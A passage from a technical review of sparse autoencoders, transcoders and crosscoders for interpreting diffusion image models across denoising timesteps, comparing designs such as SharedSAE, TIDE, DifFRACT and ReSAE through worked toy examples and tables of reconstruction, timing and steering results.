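$$W_{\text{enc}}\, x_{\text{mod}} = W_{\text{enc}}\bigl(x \odot (1 + \text{scale}(t))\bigr) + W_{\text{enc}}\,\text{shift}(t) .$$

The last term also gives every feature a bias that depends on the timestep. TIDE can only produce biases that result from some shift of the input, while SharedSAE can set each feature's bias separately. But TIDE's scale can change how much weight the encoder gives to individual dimensions at different timesteps, which SharedSAE can't do.

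Lei and Yao trained the dictionary on 10,000 prompts and 50-step runs. They compared its reconstruction error with that of the single-step dictionaries from SDXL Turbo, on the same 500 new prompts.

| Block | FVU, shared dictionary, 50 steps | FVU, single-step dictionaries, one step |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.403 | 0.557 |
| mid.0 | 0.455 | 0.533 |
| up.0.0 | 0.364 | 0.458 |
| up.0.1 | 0.379 | 0.420 |
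| Average | 0.400 | 0.492 |

The shared dictionary has the lower error in every block, but the two columns give errors on different activations. Lei and Yao tested the single-step dictionaries in their original setting, on one denoising step without guidance, and tested their own on a whole SDXL run. Reproducing the drift of the average activation may also improve the 50-step figures.

The single-step figures are also much worse than those Surkov and colleagues published. With $k$ = 20 and half as many features, their dictionaries had FVUs between 0.21 and 0.34. Block down.2.1 has the lowest error in their measurements but the highest in Lei and Yao's. These differences might come from different prompts or image sizes, but they suggest that the single-step dictionaries were used under conditions that didn't suit them. The table therefore can't establish that one shared dictionary reconstructs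 better than separate ones, but it shows that a single dictionary can explain about 60% of the variance across four blocks and 50 steps with only 20 active features.

To test what the timestep bias contributes, Lei and Yao retrained the autoencoder without it. With each version, they selected the ten features most closely tied to a concept over one stretch of the run, then shifted the stretch and selected again. They compared the two lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Averaged over eight concepts, the overlap was 0.735 with the bias and 0.720 without it, which corresponds to about 8.5 and 8.4 shared features out of ten.

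Changing the random seed had a larger effect. Lists from the same prompts but different starting noise had an overlap of only 0.525, or about seven shared features. Lei and Yao suggest that random differences accumulate over 50 steps. They don't report the reconstruction error for the version without the bias, so the bias's effect on reconstruction is unknown.

The adapters made a bigger difference than the bias. Without them, the dictionary's effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions its 10,240 features span, fell from 433 to 187. At least for these four blocks, differences between blocks seem to make a dictionary harder to share than differences between timesteps do.

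### Fading features and the timestep bias

A shared dictionary lets researchers see directly which features represent a concept at each step. Lei and Yao found that the overlap fell in all four blocks. In down.2.1, the drop means that about one more of the first step's top five features had dropped out by the end of the run.

For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, the features in up.0.1 strengthened and eventually overtook those in down.2.1, which weakened. Because the overall size of activations also changes, Lei and Yao calculated each block's share of a concept's total strength. The share of down.2.1 generally fell while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 rose, but down.2.1 usually kept the largest share.

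Part of this pattern could come from the timestep bias. Suppose an activation stays the same throughout the run, and two features score 1.0 and 0.9 before the bias is added. If the late-step bias adds 0.2 to the second feature and nothing to the first, the second now scores higher, at 1.1, even though nothing in the diffusion model has changed.

The bias can also change the blocks' shares. If a feature has strengths of 4 and 1 in two blocks, the first block's share is 80%, but adding 1 to both strengths lowers it to 71%. Lei and Yao had already trained a version without the bias and could have repeated the measurement on it, but they report the drift only for the full model.

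The dictionary is also less neutral between blocks than a pooled one would be, because an additional loss term encourages the other blocks' average codes to resemble those of mid.0. If a feature appears in several blocks, this term may be part of the reason.

Lei and Yao are careful not to equate a feature's fixed direction with a fixed effect. They derive the effect of a small change in feature $j$, at block $b$ and timestep $t$, on the path that the image follows during denoising:

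$$\psi_{j,b,t} = \kappa_t\, \sigma_b\, J_{b,t}\, D_j .$$

Here $D_j$ is the feature's direction in the dictionary and $\sigma_b$ reverses the division by the block's typical size. The matrix $J_{b,t}$ describes how the predicted noise responds to small changes in the block's output, and the number $\kappa_t$ comes from the noise schedule. Only $D_j$ is the same at every timestep. $J_{b,t}$ also depends on the prompt and the current image, so a feature can have different effects in two images at the same timestep. Lei and Yao didn't measure $J_{b,t}$ along the run, so we can tell from the formula how the effect can change, but we can't tell by how much.

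### When the timestep matters most

*DifFRACT* has the most informative comparison with and without the timestep because it also varies the number of active features. Its transcoders predict the output of small feed-forward networks inside Flux-schnell. The timestep affects these networks only through their input, and the transcoders correct for this effect in the same way as TIDE.

Flux has separate networks for image tokens and text tokens in its first 19 blocks. The researchers trained transcoders with 49,152 features for both kinds of token in the first 16 of these blocks, using four-step runs. For two of the layers, they retrained the transcoders without the timestep as an input, at three levels of sparsity. The table shows results for the middle level, with error measured as the fraction of variance unexplained.

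| Tokens and layer | Error with timestep | Error without | Active features with timestep | Active features without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, layer 6 | 0.283 | 0.306 | 138 | 126 |
| Image, layer 12 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 192 | 202 |
| Text, layer 6 | 0.0088 | 0.0174 | | Slightly more |
| Text, layer 12 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 23 | 109 |

Adding the timestep as an input made practically no difference for image tokens. The small gap in layer 6 disappeared after accounting for the number of active features. Only text tokens benefited, with a lower error in layer 6 and a sparser code in layer 12.

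An image token's activation probably reveals the noise level by itself, because the noise is part of the input. The prompt stays the same at every step, so much of the variation in a text token's activation may come from the timestep. A scale and a shift are well suited to removing that kind of variation. The researchers also padded every prompt to 512 tokens, and most of their text data was padding. Padding tokens have little content of their own, which would make the timestep's share of the variation even larger.

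The text errors are tiny, so doubling the error in layer 6 only lowers the variance the transcoder explains from 99.1% to 98.3%. The gain in sparsity at layer 12 is more useful, because a code with 23 active features is much easier to interpret than one with 109.

For image tokens, neither TIDE nor *DifFRACT* gives strong evidence that the autoencoder needs the timestep as an input. But *DifFRACT* covers only four timesteps, and its transcoders leave almost 30% of the variance in image tokens unexplained whether or not they receive the timestep. Adding the timestep can't recover that variance if the cause is too few active features or a decoder that can't adapt.

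The researchers also traced what makes a feature fire at different steps. For 20 image features, each with its own prompt, they calculated how much of the feature's score came from text tokens and how much from image tokens. Text tokens contributed 89.9% at the first of the four steps and 5.4% at the last. Flux-dev showed a similar change, and Stable Diffusion 3.5, another diffusion transformer, moved in the same direction but only about halfway.

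Interventions support this result. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never did. The effect of these features therefore depended on the timestep, even though their directions were the same throughout.

### One direction per feature

In all of these designs, the encoder may know the timestep but the decoder doesn't. The reconstruction has the form

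$$\hat{x}_t = b + \sum_j z_j(x_t, t)\, d_j ,$$

where the strengths $z_j$ can depend on the timestep, while the offset $b$ and the directions $d_j$ are the same for the whole run. Changes of scale cause no trouble here, because the autoencoder can raise or lower the strengths. Shifts and rotations are harder.

In the earlier example of dog fur, the activation is (3, 2, 0), the features lie along the three axes, and $k$ = 2. Suppose a shift at some timestep turns the activation into (3, 2, 4). If the encoder subtracts the shift, it keeps "dog" and "fur", and the decoder returns (3, 2, 0). The squared error is 16 because the decoder cannot add the shift back. If the encoder doesn't subtract the shift, it keeps "dog" and the third feature, and the squared error is 4. Training would therefore favor the less meaningful code. For subtracting the shift to help, the autoencoder also needs an offset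 $b(t)$ that adds it back after decoding.

If a concept's direction rotates between timesteps, a different feature has to represent it. Suppose the direction for "dog" changes from (1, 0, 0) at an early step to (0.6, 0, 0.8) at a late one, so the patch's activation becomes (1.8, 2, 2.4). A fourth feature in the dictionary points in the new direction.

| Feature | Direction | Score, early step | Score, late step | Late score with timestep bias |
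|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (early "dog") | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 ("fur") | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 (late "dog") | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At the early step, features 1 and 2 reconstruct the activation perfectly. At the late step, TopK keeps features 4 and 3 and loses the fur, giving a squared error of 9.76 when the activation's squared length is 13. With a bias of −1 on feature 3 at late steps, TopK keeps features 4 and 2 instead, and the reconstruction is perfect again. The timestep therefore helps the encoder select the right features, but "dog" is still feature 1 at the early step and feature 4 at the late step.

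Lei and Yao's decoder and the one in *DifFRACT* clearly have this limit. TIDE's decoder equation doesn't contain the timestep either, but Huang and colleagues don't say whether they reverse the scale and shift after decoding. If they do, the reversal divides dimension $i$ of every feature's direction by $1 + \text{scale}_i(t)$, so the directions can change during the run. But the same factors would apply to all features, so two concepts that use the same dimensions could not change independently.

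The extra features needn't use much of the dictionary's capacity. If a direction makes a quarter turn during the run, two well-placed features are enough for one of them to always have a cosine of at least 0.9 with it, which leaves at most 19% of its squared length unexplained. Four features reduce this to about 4%. The extra features are a bigger problem for interpretation, because the falling overlap that Lei and Yao measured could mean that a concept lost importance or that it moved to a neighboring feature.

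A shared dictionary at least makes it easier to tell whether a feature's direction has rotated or the network has begun to represent something else. When one feature replaces another, both directions come from the same training run, so random initialization can't explain the difference between them, whereas it could with separate dictionaries. If the old and new features have a high cosine similarity and fire on the same patches, a rotation is a likely explanation. If their directions are unrelated, the network has probably begun to represent something else. Lei and Yao don't report this comparison for the features they saw fade and emerge.

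Giving each feature a separate direction at every timestep would remove the limit, but 50 versions of SharedSAE's decoder would have 655 million weights instead of about 13 million. The training method would also have to make each feature represent the same concept at every step, because an encoder that receives one activation at a time has no information about earlier steps.

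## One dictionary for the whole trajectory

An autoencoder can give each feature a separate direction at every timestep if its input covers several timesteps at once. The simplest way to build such an input is to join the activations from one image position during a run into one long vector. Yeung and colleagues did this for the cross-attention layer in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using six timesteps, ten steps apart. Each activation has 1,280 numbers, so the joined vector has 7,680, and one dictionary of 3,840 features reconstructs the whole vector.

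With $h_0, \dots, h_5$ for the six activations, the reconstruction at kept timestep $i$ is

$$\hat h_i = b_i + \sum_j z_j\, d_{j,i} .$$

Each feature has one strength $z_j$ for the entire run and six directions $d_{j,0}, \dots, d_{j,5}$, unlike in a shared dictionary. A single feature can therefore represent a "dog" direction that rotates during generation.

Each feature's course across the timesteps is fixed, so changing $z_j$ makes it stronger or weaker but cannot delay it. If a dog takes shape by the second kept timestep in one picture and by the third in another, the two runs need different features.

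Joining activations in this way turns the autoencoder into a crosscoder with timesteps in place of layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one on all 18 layers of a language model. Most features' directions were far more similar across layers than chance would produce, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. A crosscoder treats directions at different layers as one feature if they are active on the same data, even when the directions differ. In a diffusion model, the training method therefore links a feature's early and late directions, which might belong to one concept whose direction has rotated or to two concepts that tend to appear in the same pictures.

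### Why the raw trajectory is a poor input

Activations at neighbouring noise levels can largely be predicted from each other, so most of the long vector is redundant. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct it reduces its error most by encoding content that persists across noise levels.

Suppose each activation is a single number, there are four timesteps, and anything in the activation shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step. Content of size 1 that enters at the first timestep gives the vector (1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51), which has a squared length of 2.31. Content of size 1 that enters at the last timestep gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which has a squared length of 1. Missing the early content therefore adds more than twice as much to the autoencoder's squared reconstruction error as missing the late content, although the network added the same amount in both cases.

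The raw vector also makes it harder to tell when content enters. Content that enters at the second timestep gives (0, 1, 0.8, 0.64), which has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the vector for content that enters at the first. A feature for the earlier content can therefore represent the later content and account for 57% of that content's vector's squared length. Having only about 50 active features for a whole trajectory encourages such substitutions, and the resulting features mostly describe what the network carries forward.

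### Training on what each step adds

Yeung and colleagues therefore remove the predictable part before training. They call the method ReSAE, for residualized sparse autoencoder. It works as follows.

1. **Normalise.** At each kept timestep, subtract the mean activation and divide every dimension by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} .$$

2. **Fit a prediction.** For each pair of neighbouring timesteps, find the matrix $W_i$ and offset $c_i$ that best predict the later activation from the earlier one. The method is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights:

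$$\min_{W_i,\,c_i}\; \sum \lVert \tilde h_i - W_i \tilde h_{i-1} - c_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W_i \rVert^2 .$$

3. **Keep the remainders.** Subtract the prediction from the activation:

$$r_i = \tilde h_i - W_i \tilde h_{i-1} - c_i .$$

4. **Train the autoencoder** on the first activation and the five remainders, $(\tilde h_0, r_1, \dots, r_5)$. A second normalization first brings all six parts to a similar scale. The autoencoder uses BatchTopK with an average of 50 active features per trajectory.

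5. **Map each feature back.** After undoing the second normalization, a feature consists of six pieces $u_0, \dots, u_5$, the last five of which describe remainders. Its course in activation space follows from

$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i ,$$

and multiplying each $\phi_i$ by $\sigma_i$ restores the original units.

In the toy example, the fitted map is multiplication by 0.8. Content of size 1 that enters at the second timestep has the raw vector (0, 1, 0.8, 0.64). The map predicts the third and fourth values exactly, as 0.8 × 1 and 0.8 × 0.8, so the residual vector is (0, 1, 0, 0). Reversing the subtraction starts from 0, adds 1 at the second timestep, and multiplies by 0.8 twice to recover 0.8 and 0.64. If something reinforced the content so that it stayed at 1 at the third timestep, the residual there would be 0.2.

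The remainder therefore shows when content appears and when it deviates from what was expected. Content from the first and second timesteps, which overlapped heavily in the raw vectors, becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), with a cosine similarity of zero.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, each of the 64 image positions has its own map, so the same feature can follow a slightly different course in the corner of the picture than in the middle. An earlier version of the paper used one map for all positions.

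*Priors in Time* is a precedent from language models. In it, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation lies in the space spanned by the activations of the preceding 500 tokens. They argue that ordinary sparse autoencoders ignore this because their training objective treats the codes at different positions as independent. The method they propose splits each activation into a part that a learned attention mechanism predicts from the context and a novel part at right angles to it. The predictable part gets its own code, which proved useful by itself, for example for dividing a story into events. ReSAE has no separate code for slow content and represents it through the feature that introduced it and the linear maps that carry it forward.

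### The same autoencoder under a different measure of error

Subtracting the predictions discards no information. Adding them back to the remainders one timestep at a time, starting from the first activation, recovers every activation exactly. ReSAE amounts to training on the raw trajectory with a different definition of a good reconstruction.

To see why, let $e_i$ be the error in the reconstruction of $\tilde h_i$. The offsets $c_i$ cancel when subtracting the reconstructed remainder from the true one, which leaves an error of $e_i - W_i e_{i-1}$. Ignoring the second normalization, the two losses are

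$$\text{raw:}\;\; \sum_{i=0}^{5} \lVert e_i \rVert^2, \qquad\quad \text{residual:}\;\; \lVert e_0 \rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lVert e_i - W_i e_{i-1} \rVert^2 .$$

The encoder and decoder can compensate for the change of input. Before BatchTopK, a feature's score is a weighted sum of the input numbers. The remainders are weighted sums of the activations (plus constants), so an encoder on the raw trajectory could compute the same scores with different weights. The decoder can likewise absorb the formula that maps remainders back to activations. The two autoencoders can therefore produce the same codes and reconstructions, but they differ in which ones training favors.

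The toy example makes the difference concrete.

| What the reconstruction gets wrong | Error at the four timesteps | Raw loss | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses content that entered at the first timestep | (1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51) | 2.31 | 1 |
| Misses content that entered at the second | (0, 1, 0.8, 0.64) | 2.05 | 1 |
| Misses content that entered at the fourth | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Misses the second timestep only, then recovers | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.64 |

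Under the residual loss, failing to capture content adds the same penalty no matter when the content appeared, because an error that persists as expected counts only once. An error that appears and then disappears adds a larger penalty, because its disappearance also deviates from the fitted course.

The second normalization changes the weights further by dividing each remainder by its typical size, so a transition where little new happens counts as much as one where a lot does. This helps the autoencoder find faint late content, but could also lead it to learn features for noise.

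### Two predictions and their tests

Yeung and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReSAE reconstructs remainders better and raw activations worse than a dictionary trained on the joined raw activations. Both results are what we would expect if the change of loss matters in practice.

| Explained variance | ReSAE | Raw trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.467 | 0.581 |
| Remainders | 0.311 | 0.185 |

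ReSAE scores lower on raw activations because the linear maps carry its errors forward. If it misses content at one timestep, the error adds to the residual loss once but lowers the explained variance of the raw activations at that timestep and all later ones.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite order, with the residualized dictionaries ahead on raw activations as well. In that test, the linear map received the true activation from the previous timestep, so the autoencoder only had to supply the remainder. A linear map that explains 66.5% of the variance and an autoencoder that captures 31% of the rest would together explain roughly 77%, most of it without using the sparse code. The current figure of 0.467 is a fairer measure of what the code contains.

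Whether the loss on raw activations matters depends on how the network uses them. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea across the layers of language models, with a separate autoencoder for each layer. Residualizing lowered explained variance in the small model Pythia-1.4B from 0.823–0.902 to 0.780–0.864, depending on sparsity. But when they replaced the activations of four layers with reconstructions computed from the original activations, the residualized version preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity. When each replacement also altered the input of the next, the residualized version did better only with 160 or more active features. So a dictionary with lower explained variance can retain more of what the network uses, at least in a language model. The corresponding test in a diffusion model is to run generation with the reconstructions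 in place and compare the images.

ReSAE's score of 0.311 on the remainders is also low in absolute terms. ReSAE describes what enters at each timestep better than the raw dictionary does, but its reconstruction still misses more than two thirds of that variance.

The second prediction is that each ReSAE feature should concentrate in one part of the residual vector, because content that enters at one timestep occupies one part of it. Yeung and colleagues gave each feature a temporal profile, the share of its course that enters at each of the five transitions between kept timesteps. A feature spread evenly over the run would have a fifth of its profile on each transition. In ReSAE, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their profile on a single transition, compared with 4% in the raw dictionary.

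This comparison favors ReSAE because the profile uses the same fitted maps that ReSAE was trained with. If a raw-trained feature departs slightly from the linear prediction at every timestep, its profile is spread out even when the feature has an obvious starting point. Yeung and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the fitted dynamics. At the same threshold, 59% of ReSAE's features and 37% of the raw dictionary's qualified. The difference fell from 60 percentage points to 22, almost entirely because the raw dictionary's figure rose. ReSAE's features are still more concentrated in time, but a good part of the first result comes from the choice of coordinates.

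A concentrated profile also doesn't prove that the network introduced anything at that transition, because the training loss encourages features with such profiles, much as training with TopK encourages sparse ones. Showing that the timing is real requires runs where something changes at a known step, so Yeung and colleagues switched prompts during generation.

### Early, middle and late features

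Yeung and colleagues classified a feature as early if at least half of its profile, measured by squared size, fell on the first transition, middle if that share fell on the second and third, and late if it fell on the last two.

They ranked the features in each group by a score that favors strong but infrequent firing. They considered only features active on 5% to 35% of image positions, skipped any that closely duplicated one already chosen, and kept eight per group. To find out what these features respond to, they generated 10,000 new images and looked at the six that activated each feature most.

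- The early example is the highest-ranked of its group. All six images have a woman as the main subject.
- The middle example ranked second, and its images show the front of a house with a lawn or driveway. The first-ranked feature had no clear location in the picture.
- The late example fires on necklaces on display busts.

The late example is unrepresentative, though the three examples seem to fit the coarse-to-fine order of generation, with the main subject first and jewellery last. None of the other seven late features had top images that shared an object. Six of the eight late features put most of their activation on the border of the 8-by-8 grid, compared with 44% for a feature that fired evenly across the picture. The per-timestep dictionaries of Tinaz and colleagues had similar position-specific features. ReSAE as a whole doesn't favor the border more than the raw dictionary does,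 so residualizing is probably not the cause. The late features may respond to texture or to remaining noise, in which case checking their top images for a shared object is the wrong test.

The directions $\phi_i$ also show whether a feature rotates. In the earlier version of the paper, which used five timesteps and defined the groups by the length of $\phi_i$, early features changed direction less across the run than middle and late ones, and covered more of the picture. Yeung and colleagues took this as a sign that early features persist while later ones are specific to a timestep.

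The similarity measure may exaggerate this difference. It averages the cosine over all pairs of timesteps, including timesteps before a late feature has entered. There, $\phi_i$ may be tiny and point in almost any direction, but its cosine counts as much as any other. Comparing directions only once a feature has entered would test rotation more fairly. Even then, the result would depend partly on the fitted maps, which determine how a feature's direction continues unless a later remainder corrects it.

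### What the linear maps and the six timesteps miss

ReSAE treats whatever a linear map fails to predict as new, but some of it may be predictable in other ways. For example, a network might double a texture's strength when the texture lies on an animal and remove it elsewhere. No single linear map can predict both outcomes, so a remainder appears even though the earlier activation contained all the relevant information. Each map also uses only the same image position at the previous kept timestep, so content that self-attention moves from one patch to another would look new at its destination.

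For Stable Diffusion, the method has been tried on one layer, and other layers may be less predictable. Where the linear maps predict little, residualizing leaves the activations almost unchanged. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) (not the similarly titled paper by Liu and colleagues) reports that activations on a U-Net's downsampling side change little between adjacent steps, while those on the upsampling side change substantially. In a video diffusion transformer, *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) found that activations in the middle layers stayed similar across all 50 steps, but those in the last few layers depended much more on the step. Yeung and colleagues also applied ReSAE to one block of DiT-XL/2, where separate maps for each position overfitted and a single shared map worked better.

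The dictionary also depends on the sampling schedule. It joins six timesteps, which is more than a four-step model has, and the maps describe gaps of ten steps in a 50-step run with a guidance scale of 7.5. A 25-step run could supply activations at similar noise levels, but a different sampler or guidance scale may change how activations at one timestep lead to those at the next, which would require new maps and perhaps a new dictionary.

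Because the method keeps only six timesteps, it can locate when a feature appears only to within a window of ten steps, and it misses anything that appears and vanishes inside a window. The encoder also needs all six activations to compute a code, so unlike a per-timestep or shared dictionary, a trajectory dictionary cannot measure which features are active halfway through a run until the run has finished.

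A crosscoder variant might relax this last restriction. Lindsey and colleagues tested features that each read from one layer and reconstruct that layer and all later ones. If timesteps replaced layers, each feature would need only the activation at its own starting timestep. In their experiments, this variant needed three to four times as many features to match the full crosscoder, though it used computing power slightly more efficiently.

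Keeping more timesteps would improve the resolution, but the number of weights would rise quickly. The current autoencoder has about 59 million weights, six times as many as six separate dictionaries with the same total number of features. If the dictionary grew in proportion to its input, an autoencoder covering all 50 steps would have about 4.1 billion. The method also uses a separate linear map for each position and transition. The six-timestep version already needs 320 of these maps, which contain 524 million numbers in total, almost nine times as many as the autoencoder.

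Training for the earlier version took about 672 hours on A100 graphics cards, while generating the images and recording their activations took 11. The 672 hours cover every design and setting in the reported comparisons, so training a single dictionary takes far less time. For one layer of one model, the recordings take up 48 gibibytes for every tenth timestep and 409 for the full trajectories.

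## The designs compared on the same model

Most figures for the different designs come from different models, layers and prompts, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Yeung and colleagues trained several designs on the same activations, from the cross-attention layer in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and ran the same tests on all of them. They also invented one of the designs, ReSAE, and made most of the tests, so results in ReSAE's favor call for more caution than results against it.

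The main comparison covers four designs with 3,840 features each and roughly the same number of active features per run:

- ReSAE has an average of 50 active features for the whole trajectory.
- The raw trajectory dictionary also has 50.
- The per-timestep design consists of six dictionaries of 640 features with 10 active in each, or 60 in total.
- The pooled dictionary has 8 active features at each of the six kept timesteps, or 48 in total.

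After the first timestep, the per-timestep dictionaries encode ReSAE's remainders, whereas those of Tinaz and colleagues encode the activations themselves. The pooled dictionary's input activations are standardized separately at each timestep, which already removes shifts and changes of scale. When the number of features is matched, the trajectory dictionaries have about six times as many weights as the other two designs.

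Each design reconstructed the kind of data it was trained on well, but none was best on both raw activations and remainders. On raw activations, the raw trajectory dictionary explained the most variance, followed by the pooled dictionary (52.6%), ReSAE, and the per-timestep dictionaries (44.0%). On remainders, the order was reversed, with the per-timestep dictionaries first at 33.3% and the pooled dictionary third at 20.2%.

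A dictionary can also score high and still be almost useless. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders on two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features, which left very little to interpret or steer with.

### Changing the prompt at a known step

The prompt-switch test measures how well a code shows when new content entered the run. Yeung and colleagues used 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench. For each pair, they generated an image from the first prompt, then repeated the run four times, switching to the second prompt at the second, third, fourth or fifth kept timestep. This gave 1,160 runs in which the switch point was known.

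They subtracted the unswitched run's code from the switched run's code, averaged the difference over the edited part of the picture, and trained a classifier to predict the switch step from the result. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Design | Inputs to the classifier | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-timestep (on remainders) | 3,840 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
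| ReSAE | 3,840 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 23,040 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Raw trajectory | 3,840 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

(For the pooled dictionary, "five features" means five features at all six timesteps, or 30 numbers.)

The five-feature version is closer to how people use a dictionary, because they don't read thousands of features at once. In that version, the per-timestep dictionaries lead ReSAE by only 0.025, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

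When all features are used, the design of the per-timestep dictionaries almost guarantees that they do best. Before the switch, the two runs have the same noise and the same prompt, so their activations are identical. Each feature in these dictionaries belongs to one known timestep. If the features of the first three timesteps are unchanged and those of the fourth have changed, the prompt must have changed at the fourth. Applying this rule by hand would give the right answer almost every time. The classifier reached only 0.63, probably because it had to learn the rule from about a thousand examples in which different prompts change different features.

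A trajectory dictionary uses a single code for the whole run, without such labels. A change at any timestep can alter the strength of any feature, so the classifier has to learn which features tend to go with late changes.

But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because the pooled dictionary has them too. It gives the classifier six codes in order, with no differences before the switch, and still scored only 0.35. One likely reason is that it encodes whole activations. After an early switch, these differ at every later timestep, whereas remainders differ most at the switch itself. The comparison doesn't include per-timestep dictionaries trained on raw activations, so it is unclear how much of the 0.63 comes from using remainders.

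The pooled dictionary also gave the classifier six times as many inputs, and extra inputs hurt ReSAE as well. When the classifier used all features, ReSAE's accuracy fell from 0.51 with a dictionary of 1,920 features to 0.35 with 15,360. With 15,360 features, its lead over an equally large raw trajectory dictionary was too small to be reliable. When the classifier used only five features, ReSAE's accuracy was 0.05 to 0.14 higher than the raw trajectory dictionary's at all seven combinations of dictionary size and sparsity.

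A classifier given the difference between the activations, without any dictionary, scored 0.51 to 0.53. The switch step is therefore somewhat harder to recover with ReSAE at its default size than from the activations directly, and easier with the per-timestep dictionaries.

### Finding the onset without a classifier

A classifier could also identify the switch step from the size of the code difference alone, even if individual features contained no information about timing. This is possible because an early switch changes the picture much more than a late one. For the four switch steps in order, the 90th percentile of the LPIPS distance within the edited region was 0.63, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04.

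Yeung and colleagues also inferred when the change began without training a classifier, using the temporal profiles of the five features whose strength had changed most. These profiles come only from the dictionary, so they don't depend on the run being tested.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, feature A changed by 3 and has 70% of its profile on the second transition and 10% on each of the other three. Feature B changed by 1 and has 60% on the first transition, 20% on the second and 10% on each of the other two. Multiplying each change by its profile and adding the results gives 0.9, 2.3, 0.4 and 0.4, so the second transition is the most likely. Doubling both changes would double all four totals and leave the answer the same, so this method doesn't rely on the overall size of the change.

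ReSAE identified the correct onset in 60% of runs, compared with 25% for the raw trajectory dictionary. The raw dictionary identified the first transition as the onset in 98% to 99% of runs, regardless of when the switch happened. In the raw dictionary, 79% of features change most at the first transition, compared with 45% in ReSAE, so the raw dictionary's features contain little information about later events.

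The 60% is the most favorable of several figures for ReSAE, and it uses profiles computed with ReSAE's own linear maps. With profiles based on plain differences between neighbouring timesteps, ReSAE's accuracy drops to 46%, against 25% for the raw dictionary. Yeung and colleagues had specified a different analysis in advance, which weighted features by their contribution to the trained classifier's answer and estimated where the change peaked. It gave ReSAE 36%, against 25%. ReSAE leads in every version, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the method.

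As a control, they applied the method to the 290 pairs with the second prompt in place from the first step. ReSAE's answer was the first transition, which is correct, in 260 of them. This control is weak because a dictionary that always gave that answer would get all 290 right.

With per-timestep and pooled dictionaries, one can compare the codes of two runs at each timestep and see where they first differ, so this kind of attribution isn't needed. ReSAE's result matters because ReSAE compresses the run into one code that still preserves some of the timing.

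The codes contain much less information about the kind of edit. Yeung and colleagues tried to predict which of nine editing categories each prompt pair belonged to, again from five features. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of a category above a random example from outside it, so chance is 0.5. ReSAE scored 0.513 and the raw trajectory dictionary 0.547. The size of the code difference alone scored higher, at 0.557 and 0.573 respectively, so the five features predicted the category less well than that single number.

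### Steering at equal distortion

A stronger edit usually moves an image closer to the target prompt but also damages more of the original, so a fair comparison holds distortion equal. An earlier version of the paper by Yeung and colleagues instead used the same nominal strength for every design and divided the gain toward the target prompt by the distortion. ReSAE had the highest ratio, 0.69, compared with 0.45 for per-timestep dictionaries trained on remainders and 0.17 for those trained on raw activations.

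That comparison put the per-timestep designs at a disadvantage. It selected features at the first timestep and reused their feature numbers at all later timesteps, but the same number may refer to unrelated features in separately trained dictionaries.

The current version uses the full difference between the target and source codes rather than selected features. For each of 296 RIEBench pairs, it averages this difference over the edited regions and decodes it into a steering direction for each timestep. Yeung and colleagues added these directions to the source run at several strengths. They measured the gain in CLIP similarity to the target prompt and interpolated it at two fixed LPIPS distances from the original image.

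| Method | Gain at LPIPS 0.15 | Gain at LPIPS 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-timestep on remainders, 10 active per timestep | 0.198 | 0.365 |
| Per-timestep on raw activations, 10 active | 0.190 | 0.387 |
| ReSAE | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| Per-timestep on remainders, 50 active | 0.163 | 0.279 |
| Raw trajectory | 0.146 | 0.330 |
| No dictionary | 0.139 | 0.319 |
| First-timestep dictionary, reused at all steps | 0.135 | 0.251 |
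| Pooled | 0.106 | 0.204 |
| Per-timestep on raw activations, 50 active | 0.099 | 0.255 |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For example, ReSAE's gain at LPIPS 0.25 has a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.49. Only its lead over the pooled dictionary at that distance has an interval that excludes zero, while the interval for its deficit against the per-timestep dictionaries with 10 active features includes zero.

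All the gains are also small. In the earlier version of the paper, generating the image directly from the target prompt raised the similarity by 3.1, about eight times the best result in the table, but it changed the image far more.

The method without a dictionary adds the difference between the average activations of the two edited regions. It does about as well as most of the dictionaries, as a similar baseline did for SDXL Turbo, because decoding the difference between two complete codes gives approximately the same direction. The experiment shows that the reconstructions are good enough for steering, but it doesn't test whether a few features from one design make better edits than a few from another.

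The reused dictionary's gains weren't reliably lower than ReSAE's, even though it was trained on the first timestep of ordinary Stable Diffusion rather than on a distilled model like SDXL Turbo.

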